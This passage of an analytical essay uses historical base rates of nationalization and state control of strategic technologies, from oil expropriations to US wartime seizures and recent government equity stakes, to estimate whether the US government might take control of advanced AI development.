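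Minor had expected expropriation to stay rare, while Kennedy had warned that debt and foreign pressure could bring it back. It returned, but during an oil price boom. The price rose from $10 a barrel in 1998 to over $100 in 2008, according to the Baker Institute's *Is Resource Nationalism Fading in Latin America?* (2014). Cakir Melek, an economist at the Kansas City Federal Reserve, lists expropriations in six countries in 2006 and 2007, including Russia, Venezuela and Bolivia. Shell, for example, had to sell a controlling stake in the Sakhalin-2 field to Gazprom, the Russian state gas company.

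The war in Ukraine later led to a separate surge of nationalization in Russia. Russian Life (2024) reports that prosecutors filed three nationalization claims a year in 2020 and 2021, and many more after the invasion.

### Why the waves rise and fall

Ideology helps explain which governments wanted state ownership, but not which of them acted. Kennedy compares four South American presidents who were drawn to socialist ideas of ownership: Salvador Allende of Chile and, before him, Goulart of Brazil, Perón of Argentina and Paz of Bolivia. Only Allende expropriated foreign firms across the whole economy. Foreigners still dominated copper, Chile's most important industry, while the other three countries had no comparable foreign-owned industry left.

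Governments sold state companies because the companies performed poorly. An earlier version of *From State to Market* gives this as a main reason for the large privatization programmes. Poor performance does not explain the timing of the sales, however, because state companies had also disappointed governments during the 1960s and 1970s, when takeovers were increasing. Debt and low commodity prices are the most likely explanations for the timing, at least in poorer countries.

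Bolivia went through the cycle more than once. It confiscated Standard Oil's holdings in 1937, invited foreign companies back during an economic crisis in the 1950s, and nationalized Gulf Oil in 1969 after Gulf had found and developed new gas reserves. It opened the industry to private owners again in the 1990s and took back control in 2006. Chang and colleagues explain such cycles as a trade-off between efficiency and equality. The country needs private investment when prices are low, but private ownership makes inequality worse when prices are high, so public ownership becomes more attractive.

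Security explains the wartime takeovers best. It also explains why they were brief, since the reason for most of them ended with the fighting. It explains much less of the 1970s wave, when the governments that seized oil mainly wanted the revenue and an end to foreign control, even though oil matters to every army.

### American seizures and rescues

The United States took little part in the nationalizations of the late 1940s, but it had seized private businesses in both world wars. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways, because loaded freight cars were blocking the eastern ports and the companies had failed to coordinate their traffic. The government guaranteed the owners their average income for the three years before June 1917. Rail unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress returned the lines on 1 March 1920, after federal control had cost the Treasury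 more than $1 billion.

Most American seizures in the Second World War were meant to end labour disputes. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt sent troops to a strikebound aircraft factory in California. Its owners got it back within a month. A 1943 law gave him clearer authority to take over plants, and the government seized dozens. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, out of his office because he had defied the government's labour rulings. Managers of seized businesses usually stayed in their jobs, and the owners got their property back.

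President Truman tried the same method during the Korean War. In April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills. The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 2 June that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress, which had rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will. Under the ruling, a president can still nationalize an industry if a law authorizes it.

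The next large takeovers were financial rescues. In September 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance American mortgages, and acquired almost 80% of the insurer AIG. In 2009 it received 61% of General Motors in return for rescuing the company. It sold its last AIG shares in 2012 and its last General Motors shares in 2013, losing about $10 billion on the carmaker. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under federal control in 2025.

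### The stakes of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration began acquiring shares in companies that were not failing. The R Street Institute, a think tank opposed to state ownership, counts a dozen companies in which the administration obtained shares or special vetoes within about a year. The count depends on how one treats warrants and unfinished deals such as the Westinghouse agreement. Apart from Intel, most of the early stakes were in metals and mining.

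| Company | Date | What the government obtained |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel | June 2025 | A "golden share" with vetoes over plant closures and moves abroad |
| MP Materials (rare-earth mining and magnets) | July 2025 | Preferred shares and warrants worth about 15%, for $400 million |
| Lithium Americas | October 2025 | Warrants for 5% of the company and 5% of its Nevada mining venture |
| Trilogy Metals | October 2025 | About 10%, with warrants for more |

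The Defense Department's contract with MP Materials may matter more to the business than the department's shares in the company. The department guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years, and it pays the difference whenever the market price is lower. It also promised buyers for the magnets from a new factory. China dominated the supply of both the rare-earth product and the magnets, and the department wanted an American producer that low Chinese prices could not drive out of business.

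The government obtained the golden share when US Steel was sold to Nippon Steel of Japan, a sale that needed the president's approval. The administration has since used the share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street. Truman could not legally run the steel mills in 1952, but in 2025 a president obtained a lasting veto over one of the same companies by making it a condition of the merger. The 1952 ruling restrains a president who tries to seize a company much more than one who can offer it something in exchange for control.

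### Why old takeover rates can mislead

A count of past takeovers can look like stronger evidence than it is, because governments in the same wave copied one another or reacted to the same war or oil price. Statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number in each wave, and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes within a wave are, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical outcomes. Twenty cases in two waves of ten, with *ρ* at 0.5, provide about as much information as 3.6 independent cases. Nobody has measured *ρ* for strategic technologies, but the oil studies suggest it is well above zero.

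Takeover rates also depend on the period they come from. A rate from 1945 reflects governments with wartime powers and, in Britain and France, voters who favoured public ownership. A rate from the 1990s would probably be too low for 2026, when the American government is again acquiring shares, though so far it has mostly taken minority stakes and vetoes. The wave of oil nationalizations may also be a poor guide to technologies that can move, because an oil company facing expropriation could withdraw its engineers but not its oil field. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies can produce oil only where it lies, whereas AI's promoters present it as something every country can develop.

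## Counting the cases

Two published counts put the share of important new technologies that the American government controlled during their development at 28% and 59%. The same researcher, Bill Anderson-Samways, compiled the cases for the lower figure and co-wrote the study behind the higher one. Neither count measures how often the state took a working technology from its owner.

### A base rate of 28%

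The lower figure is an exploratory estimate by Anderson-Samways, a research fellow in AI governance. Anderson-Samways collected three kinds of innovation that might resemble AGI: general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that a scientific field set out to reach, and dual-use technologies. An innovation counted as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it.

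| Innovations, 1886–2023 | Government-controlled | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 5.37 of 15.5 | 35% |
| From other years | 2.33 of 12 | 19% |
| Costly | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Less costly | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

Some counts are fractions because several groups developed the same technology under different arrangements. The electronic computer, for example, counts as one-third controlled. A project is "costly" if it took a share of GDP equivalent to more than $1 billion today. Tripling the weight of the costly cases, on the view that AGI will probably be expensive, raises the overall rate only to 31%.

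The fellow found no clear decline in government control over time. The American share of research spending among seven large economies did fall, from about 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020, but the data have gaps.

### Five reference classes and a workshop

In May 2025 Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney published *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They sorted 35 American innovations into five reference classes and applied their strict test for a government-led project, which covers both development and acquisition.

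| Reference class | How an innovation qualified | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | It cost more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | A serious field was explicitly trying to build it | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | It had both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | It came to have many uses across the economy | 40% |
| Past AI systems | It was historically significant and had over 1,000 citations | 23% |

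These rates average 52%. The figure of 59% comes from a regression that treats membership of each class as a separate influence. In simplified form:

chance of a government-led project = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is 1 if the technology belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates each *β*, the effect of belonging to the class, from the past cases. Advanced AI could belong to all five classes, so every *x* is 1. With equal weight on each class, the result is 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The interval is wide partly because the classes are small. For instance, four cases out of seven would give a rate of 57%. The estimate also extrapolates, since it is very unlikely that any AI system on the list cost 0.1% of GDP.

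A forecaster would start at 23% if they think AI most resembles earlier AI, and at 78% if they think it most resembles a megaproject. The choice between these two classes illustrates Fisher and Severini's (2025) argument in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less about AI itself.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also held a three-hour online workshop to forecast how likely a government-led project was to produce the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. The participants first made forecasts alone. They then saw one another's forecasts and the historical data, discussed them, and forecast again without having to agree.

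| Form of government-led project | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization midway through the project | 4% |
| One company under legal compulsion | 3% |
| Total | 34% |

The average 90% interval around the total ran from 11% to 61%. Policy experts gave an average forecast of 40%, and professional forecasters gave 28%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the historical data, but the group still finished far below 59%. Discussion changed few minds, and participants' first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

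Rivalry with China was the most common reason participants gave for expecting a government project. But four thought the government would rather support private companies than lead, and four thought the technology might arrive before the government could organize a project. The group gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project. The estimate from the historical classes is 77%, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney had not yet calculated it when the workshop met.

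### Why the counts differ

The two estimates probably differ mainly because they count different cases. The 59% estimate includes a class of projects defined by their enormous cost, and few private firms could ever have afforded a project costing 0.1% of GDP. The fellow's count has no such class, and only eight of its cases meet even a much lower cost threshold.

The rate also depends on whether foreign inventions are counted. The fellow kept the automobile in the denominator, though German engineers built it in 1886 and the American government had no chance to control it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney excluded the automobile and many other technologies that were not purely American, including antibiotics and the structure of DNA. If eight of the fellow's 27.5 cases were foreign inventions outside American control, removing them would raise the rate from 28% to 39%.

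The two tests of control can also give different results when a contractor does the work. A fighter aircraft that the Air Force orders from Lockheed Martin passes the stricter-sounding test, for a government-led project, because the government can start and stop the work and receives the aircraft. It might fail the fellow's test if Lockheed's engineers made most of the design decisions.

This affects how common contractors appear to be. In the fellow's count, contractors completed only 22% of the government-controlled innovations, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney found that consortia and private contracts were the most common kinds of government-led project. The fellow treated everyone on the Manhattan Project as working mainly for the government, although companies and a university ran its main sites. Counting the atomic bomb as contractors' work would raise their share to about 35%, if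 the bomb counts as one full case.

### The aeroplane and the genome

A reader objected that the fellow's count classed the aeroplane as free of government control, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government in the Second World War. The fellow replied that Anderson-Samways had looked at the inventors, the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation.

The reader answered that, under the same rule, AI would count as private whatever a government did later, because McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt invented neural networks with little government involvement. (The Navy helped pay for Rosenblatt's work.) The fellow replied that a mixture of stages seemed reasonable because nobody knows which step will be decisive for AGI. It might be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods.

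The reader's argument is stronger. Not knowing which stage is decisive is a good reason to record several stages for every technology, but it doesn't justify recording the invention of one technology and the mass production of another. Even so, including the wartime aircraft industry wouldn't raise the count of takeovers, because the manufacturers kept their companies and worked under contract.

The same reader objected to classing the decoding of the human genome as private, since the American government had started and directed the public project and paid for much of it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney later left the Human Genome Project out of their count because it was not purely American. These treatments are all defensible, but they give different rates.

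| Change to the fellow's count | Controlled | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| Leave out the genome | 7.7 of 26.5 | 29% |
| Class the genome as government-controlled | 8.7 of 27.5 | 32% |
| Class both the genome and the aeroplane as government-controlled | 9.7 of 27.5 | 35% |

### Chance and small samples

Even if every classification were right, 27.5 cases could not fix the rate precisely. A standard estimate of the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

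[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* at 0.28 and *n* at 27.5, the interval runs from 15% to 47%. The calculation assumes the cases are independent and representative, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The 15-percentage-point difference between war and peace could easily be luck. If the true rate were 28% in both periods, random variation would produce a gap at least that large about 38% of the time, or 41% by an exact test on rounded counts. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take roughly 130 innovations in each group, and there have not been that many important innovations. The difference between costly projects and the rest is even weaker evidence, because reclassifying one costly innovation as private would cut the rate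 for costly projects from 38% to 25%, almost the same as for the rest.

War may still have an effect. Histories of particular takeovers, in which officials gave their reasons, are better evidence of such an effect than these percentages are.

### No nationalizations in 35 cases

One workshop participant cited the lack of nationalizations in the historical data as a reason for a low forecast. If none of the 35 innovations moved from a private to a government laboratory midway, the observed rate is zero, but the true probability could still be higher.

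Laplace's rule of succession is one way to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* introduces the rule in connection with a forecast of when AGI will arrive. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no nationalizations in 35 cases, this gives 1/37, or 2.7%. The rule assumes that the chance was 50% before anyone had seen a case, which is far too high for nationalization. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, finds severe problems with applying the rule to AGI's arrival and proposes alternatives in which the forecaster chooses the starting probability. In a simple version, with a starting probability *f* and no successes so far, the chance on the next trial is:

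1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

A starting probability of 10% gives 2.2% after 35 cases, and one of 1% gives 0.7%.

We can calculate an upper bound on the rate without assuming a starting probability. If the true rate were 8.2%, we would see no nationalizations in 35 cases only 5% of the time, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the data. The workshop's 4% is well below this limit.

The bound is weaker than it looks, because many of the 35 projects belonged to the government from the start and could not have been nationalized. If only 17 began as private projects, the upper bound rises to 16% and the rule of succession gives 5.3%.

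The workshop's definition also makes a count of zero likely, because it covers only projects that changed hands during development. Radio was already a working industry when the Navy took it over in 1917, and the French aircraft makers had been in business for years by 1936. Two workshop participants said the American government would be more likely to nationalize an AI company after seeing a finished system's results. The 4% excludes that kind of takeover, and the 35 cases provide little evidence about it.

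### Seventeen American technologies

A count that includes takeovers of finished technologies has to cover a longer period of each technology's history. The table below uses the six levels of control, from state operation (1) to ordinary private ownership (6). The date is when the takeover or charter happened or, if there was neither, when the technology began. In the last column, C means strong state control, where the state owned or ran the technology or controlled the company that did. O means state origination, and T means takeover.

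| Technology | First developer | Highest level of control | Main trigger | About 25 years later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, 1903 | Private inventors | 4 | World wars | Private | None |
| Radio, 1917 | Private firms | 1 | First World War | Private, licensed | C, T |
| Telephones, 1918 | Private firms | 1 | First World War | Regulated monopoly | C, T |
| Radar, 1940 | Laboratories working for the state | 4 | Second World War | Private makers, military contracts | O |
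| Synthetic rubber industry, 1941 | The state, using private patents | 2 | Loss of Asian rubber | Private | C, O |
| Mass-produced penicillin, 1941 | Oxford scientists, then private firms | 4 | Second World War | Private | None |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | The state | 2 | Second World War | State | C, O |
| Biological weapons, 1943 | The state | 1 | Second World War | State, abandoned soon after | C, O |
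| Electronic computers, 1945 | A university, for the Army | 4 | Second World War | Private | O |
| Power reactors, 1957 | The state | 2 | Atomic monopoly of 1946 | Mostly private, licensed | C, O |
| Integrated circuits, 1958 | Private firms | 4 | Missile and space orders | Private | None |
| Rocket launch, about 1960 | The state and its contractors | 1 | Missiles and the space race | State | C, O |
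| Communications satellites, 1962 | Private firms, partly with NASA money | 3 | Space race, fear of an AT&T monopoly | Mixed company | None |
| Computer networks, 1969 | Contractors working for the state | 2 | Military research | State contract, private a year later | C, O |
| Genetic engineering, 1973 | University scientists | 5 | Safety | Private, licensed | None |
| Public-key encryption, 1976 | University scientists | 5 | Intelligence concerns | Private | None |
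| GPS, 1978 | The state | 1 | Military navigation | State | C, O |

The three outcomes give very different base rates.

| What counts | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state control | 9 of 17 | 53% | 31–74% |
| State origination | 9 of 17 | 53% | 31–74% |
| Takeover | 2 of 17 | 12% | 3–34% |
| Takeover, leaving out technologies that the state originated | 2 of 8 | 25% | 7–59% |

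Strong control and origination occurred at the same rate, but the technologies differ slightly. Seven of the nine cases of strong control were also cases of origination, so the American state mostly controlled technologies it had paid to create. The other two, radio and telephones, began privately and came under state operation. Radar and computers began as work for the state but did not become state property.

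The two takeovers were also short. The state gave back the telephones after a year and most of radio after three. Of the nine technologies it had originated, by contrast, it still held four about 25 years later.

Several cases could reasonably be classified differently. Standard Oil lost wartime control of its synthetic rubber patents, and counting that as a takeover would raise the total to 3 of 17, or 18%. The Army owned ENIAC, which is an argument for classifying computers as under strong control. Counting both computers and COMSAT, though the government held no COMSAT shares, would bring strong control to 11 of 17, or 65%.

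A narrow definition of nationalization could also lower the number of takeovers. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes the traditional meaning as bringing private assets under state ownership. By that definition, the telephones don't count, because the government in effect rented them, and radio counts only for the stations the Navy bought. Democracy Collaborative, an American research organization, uses a broader definition in its history of US nationalization. It includes cases in which the government took legal and operational control without ownership, so both takeovers count.

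### Which cases are missing

The 17 technologies are not a random sample. People remember the Manhattan Project partly because the state did something extraordinary, while a technology that officials thought important but left alone is easy to overlook. Adding ten such technologies would reduce the share under strong control from 53% to 33% and the share taken over from 12% to 7%. The published counts also have gaps. The way Anderson-Samways collected cases left out both CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and the F-35 stealth fighter, a huge government programme.

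Secrecy biases a count in the other direction by hiding takeovers. Including the CIA's secret purchase of Crypto AG would bring the count to 3 takeovers in 18 cases, or 17%. Other takeovers may still be secret, though probably not many involving large companies.

The American cases can't be applied directly to other governments. At least nine foreign takeovers involved strategic technologies:

- **Britain:** telephones in 1912, Short Brothers in 1943 and the companies that became British Aerospace in 1977.
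- **France:** airframes in 1936, aircraft engines in 1945 and the computer maker Bull in 1982.
- **Other countries:** Junkers in Germany in 1933, the uranium company Eldorado in Canada in 1944 and the nuclear operator TEPCO in Japan in 2012.

Adding these nine cases to the American table would raise the takeover rate to 11 of 26, or 42%. That rate would be meaningless, because these cases are notable for the takeovers and the list leaves out most of the foreign companies that stayed private. The nine cases do show that a low American rate does not prove that takeovers are rare elsewhere. Calculating a proper international rate would require listing each country's strategic technologies without regard to who ended up owning them.

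### Cases that share a cause

Many of the American cases are connected. Six of the 17 date from the Second World War, when the same president and several of the same officials made the decisions. Power reactors grew out of the bomb programme, and the first satellite launchers were converted missiles. If the technologies fall into groups of about four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 17 cases carry about as much information as seven independent cases. The interval for the takeover rate then widens from 3–34% to about 2–49%. The group size and the correlation are guesses, but assuming no correlation would be less realistic.

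Dependence between cases matters most for the takeovers, since there are only two. Woodrow Wilson's administration carried out both within sixteen months, during the same war, and cabinet members who already favoured public ownership pressed for each, so they are closer to one event than to two. In the other 15 cases, which cover the Second World War and the whole Cold War, the American government took over no technology from a private holder.

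## Which conditions went with state control

Woodrow Wilson's government took over radio and the telephones during the First World War but did not take over the aircraft makers. War alone therefore can't explain which technologies came under state control. The table below compares nine possible conditions across the seventeen American technologies, listing first the nine technologies that the state owned or ran.

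Each entry describes the time when the government was most involved. "Part" means the condition was partly present or historians could dispute whether it was present. The Cold War does not count as an acute crisis, because nearly every technology after 1945 would then meet that condition. A civilian market counts if firms were already investing to serve it.

| Technology | War or acute crisis | State as builder | State as main buyer | Scarce material or site that can be guarded | Cost beyond private means | Natural monopoly | Foreign control of a key firm | Capable private firms already in place | Large civilian market |
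|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1917 | yes | – | – | part | – | part | yes | yes | yes |
| Telephones, 1918 | yes | – | – | yes | – | part | – | yes | yes |
| Synthetic rubber, 1942 | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | – | part | part | part |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Biological weapons, 1943 | yes | yes | yes | part | – | – | – | part | – |
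| Power reactors, 1957 | – | yes | yes | yes | part | – | – | part | part |
| Rocket launch, about 1960 | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | part | – |
| Computer networks, 1975 | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | part |
| GPS, 1978 | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | part | – |
| **"Yes" under strong control** | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
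| Radar, 1940 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Aeroplanes, 1943 | yes | – | yes | – | part | – | – | yes | part |
| Penicillin, 1944 | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Computers, 1945 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Integrated circuits, 1962 | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Communications satellites, 1962 | – | part | – | yes | – | part | – | yes | yes |
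| Genetic engineering, 1976 | – | – | – | part | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Public-key encryption, 1993 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| **"Yes" under weaker control** | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

### Every condition has a counterexample

None of the nine conditions was present in every case of strong control. The two that came closest were the state building the technology and the state buying it, but neither was present for radio or the telephones. The state also built some technologies without taking control of them. The Army paid for ENIAC, for example, and the computer industry still became private. State buying was a poor guide to which technologies came under strong control, since chip makers stayed private during the Cold War even when the state was almost their only customer.

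War was almost as common among the technologies that states did not strongly control as among those they did. Penicillin makers kept their companies through the Second World War, while the state built GPS in peacetime. War does seem to matter for takeovers in particular, because both American takeovers happened during a war.

States can control a technology more easily when it depends on a scarce material or a site that can be guarded, but this does not make state ownership necessary. Congress left uranium mines in private hands in 1946, and in 1962 it gave satellite communications to a private company, COMSAT, although the government controlled the only available rockets. The military came to operate ARPANET even though the network did not depend on any such material or site.

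All four technologies that clearly cost more or carried more risk than private firms would accept came under strong state control. Nuclear power after 1957 shows that this outcome was avoidable, since private utilities bought reactors once the government had capped the companies' liability for accidents. High cost was not necessary for state control either, since private investors had already financed the industries in both takeovers.

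Radio is the only clear case of foreign control of a key firm, and the lasting remedy was a new private owner, RCA. Fairchild had a foreign-controlled parent in 1987, and the government responded to a Japanese bid for it by applying pressure rather than buying the firm. No technology on the list was clearly a natural monopoly. The telephone came closest, but the state operated it for one year, and it was a regulated private business for several decades.

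Private ownership was more common where there were capable firms and civilian customers. All eight technologies under weaker control had capable firms, and six had a large civilian market. These conditions did not guarantee that the state would stay out, since the telephone industry had both when the state took it over in 1918. A civilian market was not always necessary for private ownership either, since radar makers were private but depended on military orders.

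### When a contract leaves too much out

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor, and they apply their answer to prisons. No contract can specify everything that matters about a service. A private contractor has a stronger incentive than a government employee to improve quality and cut costs, but it ignores the harm that cutting costs does to aspects of quality the contract leaves out.

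A simplified version of the argument compares two decisions. The contractor makes a cut if:

*s* > *e*

The public benefits from the cut only if:

*s* − *h* > *e*

Here *s* is the money saved, *e* is the cost of making the change, and *h* is the harm to quality that the contract does not cover. Suppose removing guards from a plutonium store saves $5 million, costs $1 million to arrange and adds $50 million to the expected cost of theft. The contractor gains $4 million, but society as a whole, including the contractor, loses $46 million. The case for state provision is strongest when *h* is large and a contractor's extra innovation would be worth little.

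This argument fits nuclear weapons. DuPont's fee at Hanford was one dollar, so the company had nothing to gain by skimping. The argument also fits chips and cargo flights to the space station, where the buyer can test the product or see whether the spacecraft arrives. NASA could therefore safely let SpaceX keep the money it saved.

Hart and colleagues explain why a government might prefer its own staff for a service, but their explanation fits synthetic rubber and the telephone takeover badly. The government could test a tyre almost as easily as a chip, but it owned the rubber plants because companies feared losing their customers after the war, which made investment risky. Albert Burleson wanted public ownership of the telephones for political reasons that had little to do with flaws in a contract.

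### Strategic importance without state ownership

Strategic importance did not always lead to state ownership. In the United States, private companies owned both the chip and recombinant DNA industries, although Ding and Dafoe class both technologies as strategic. They find that chips are strategic in all three of the ways they describe, from high entry costs to vulnerable supply.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, may score low on Ding and Dafoe's formula, because a state that already manages them closely may neglect few of their risks and benefits. The score therefore predicts state ownership poorly, but Ding and Dafoe designed it instead to identify assets that need attention from the top of government. They warn that identifying such an asset does not justify an industrial policy. They also accept that they cannot fully test their claim that better identification makes a country richer and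 stronger, because too many other things affect a country's wealth and power.

One history of American rivalry with Japan includes a case in which dependence on a single supplier did not lead to a takeover. In November 1988 Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Other fibres could have replaced the rayon, but approving them would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. Officials from the government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. Two years earlier, the government had treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports.

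Dependence on foreign supplies has sometimes led to state ownership. Ding and Dafoe describe Winston Churchill's dilemma over converting the British navy from coal, which Britain mined, to oil, which it had to import. Oil gave ships more speed and range, and in 1914 the British government bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure a supply. The American navy also switched to oil, but the United States had large oilfields at home and left the oil companies private. Both navies needed the fuel, so military importance can't explain the difference.

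### How control changes as a technology matures

Leung models the politics of a technology in three phases. In the first, the state pays for research whose commercial value is still uncertain. In the second, companies see a market, bring in private money and become better at innovating than the state and universities. In the third, a few companies dominate, and the government uses laws and export controls to stop dangerous knowledge or products from spreading.

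The model predicts that the state will depend more on private companies for the best technology while also restricting them more. Encryption followed this pattern closely. Computers and chips did too, as commercial investment replaced federal money and export controls remained.

But the model doesn't obviously account for cases like the telephones, a mature private industry that the state took over and returned a year later. It also doesn't explain why the state kept the GPS satellites after a large market for receivers had developed. Leung's choice of cases makes such exceptions harder to see. She rated seven candidate technologies on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use, then studied aerospace, biotechnology and encryption. She excluded nuclear technology because it scored low on breadth. That was reasonable for a study of general-purpose technologies like AI, but it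 removed the clearest example of permanent state ownership.

Aerospace departed furthest from Leung's predictions. She attributes this to the companies' continuing dependence on government orders, which preserved the state's influence. Makers of integrated circuits, by contrast, depended on military orders for only a few years. How long the state remains the main buyer may therefore matter more than whether it ever was.

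### Dangerous technologies and physical assets

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compare nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. They use these cases to propose three goals for AI policy: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing the risk of catastrophe.

The same goals can lead to different kinds of ownership. Fear of catastrophe helped produce a state monopoly on nuclear technology in 1946, but in biotechnology the government gave up its biological weapons and regulated private laboratories. The basic danger of nuclear technology had not changed by 1954, but Congress allowed private reactors that year because it had begun to give more weight to commercial use. Knowing a government's goals is therefore little help in predicting who will own a technology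 unless one also knows what the government can control and which companies could do the work.

Vermeer, in his comparison for the research organization RAND, emphasizes these practical differences more. He suggests that controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. Genetic engineering may be a better model if AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, and the internet may be a better one if AI poses little risk. He advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

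The atomic bomb, rocket launch and GPS in the United States all clearly combined high cost with an asset the state could guard, and all three came under strong state control. But the state had also built all three and was their main buyer, so these cases can't show which condition led to that control. An asset the state can guard may also make it easier for the state to release a technology, as nuclear fuel did.

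### Too many explanations for seventeen cases

Overfitting means mistaking the accidents of particular cases for a general rule. Nine yes-or-no conditions can combine in 512 ways, and seventeen technologies can cover at most seventeen of those combinations. Even with only two conditions at a time, a researcher can write 288 rules of the form "A and B" or "A or B", with each condition either present or absent.

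It is easy to make a rule that fits these 17 technologies but has not been shown to predict others. One such rule is that the state takes strong control unless capable firms are clearly in place. This is right for 14 of the technologies and wrong for radio, telephones and computer networks. All three carry messages, so one could add that governments also take strong control of communications. The new rule is right for 16 and wrong only for communications satellites. If COMSAT is classed as strong state control, which is arguable, the rule fits all 17. But the second part was added to correct the first part's mistakes, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the rule would work on an eighteenth technology.

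Luck can produce striking patterns too. If high cost had nothing to do with control, the chance that all four expensive technologies would fall among the nine under strong control would be:

(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ≈ 5.3%

Such a pattern is less surprising given that the search covered nine conditions. If each condition independently had a 5.3% chance of producing such a pattern, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%.

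The entries are also open to dispute. Counting every "part" as a "yes" puts capable firms in eight of the nine cases of strong control and all eight of the others, which almost eliminates the difference. Scholars also disagree about basic entries. Leung rates the security relevance of microprocessors as low, while Ding and Dafoe consider chips critical to aircraft, radar and electronic warfare.

A fair test needs cases that played no part in forming the theory. Leung says her historical cases corroborated her model but also prompted her to refine it, so their good fit is weaker evidence than if she had fixed the model beforehand. Her predictions about AI, published in 2019, are a better test.

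### Three regularities that survive

Outside a major war, the American government owned or ran only the technologies on the list that it had built, such as power reactors, rocket launch, computer networks and GPS. A peacetime takeover of a successful private developer would break this pattern, but the government's minority stake in Intel does not. The rescue of General Motors suggests that failing companies might be an exception. The pattern does not hold abroad, since France took over private airframe makers in 1936, three years before it went to war.

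A peacetime government also seems reluctant to take over a supplier on security grounds if the supplier can deliver what the government needs. France took over its airframe makers, which had failed to reorganize, but left capable shipyards private. Britain's takeovers of its telephones and of the companies that became British Aerospace do not contradict this pattern, because revenue and ideology mattered more than security in those cases.

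The rule that states take over incapable suppliers can become circular, because a minister who wants a company can always call it incapable. To avoid this, a researcher should judge the supplier by its deliveries and test results before the government decides. If the US government had seized SpaceX in June 2025, when the company was flying most American missions successfully, that would have been strong evidence against the rule.

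Finally, governments have found it hard to hand over a service unless a private owner could expect to earn money from it. The United States sold its rubber plants to companies with customers for tyres, and private carriers replaced the NSF's backbone once they could charge for traffic. GPS stayed with the state, and investors refused to pay for Galileo while the American signal was free. A company that agreed to finance and run an open navigation signal without a subsidy or any way to charge for it would be a clear counterexample. Governments did not always give up profitable services, however. Britain and Japan kept their profitable telephone monopolies for decades.

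## What the record predicts for AI

People who expect or want the American government to build AI itself often cite the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner used it as the model for his forecast. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

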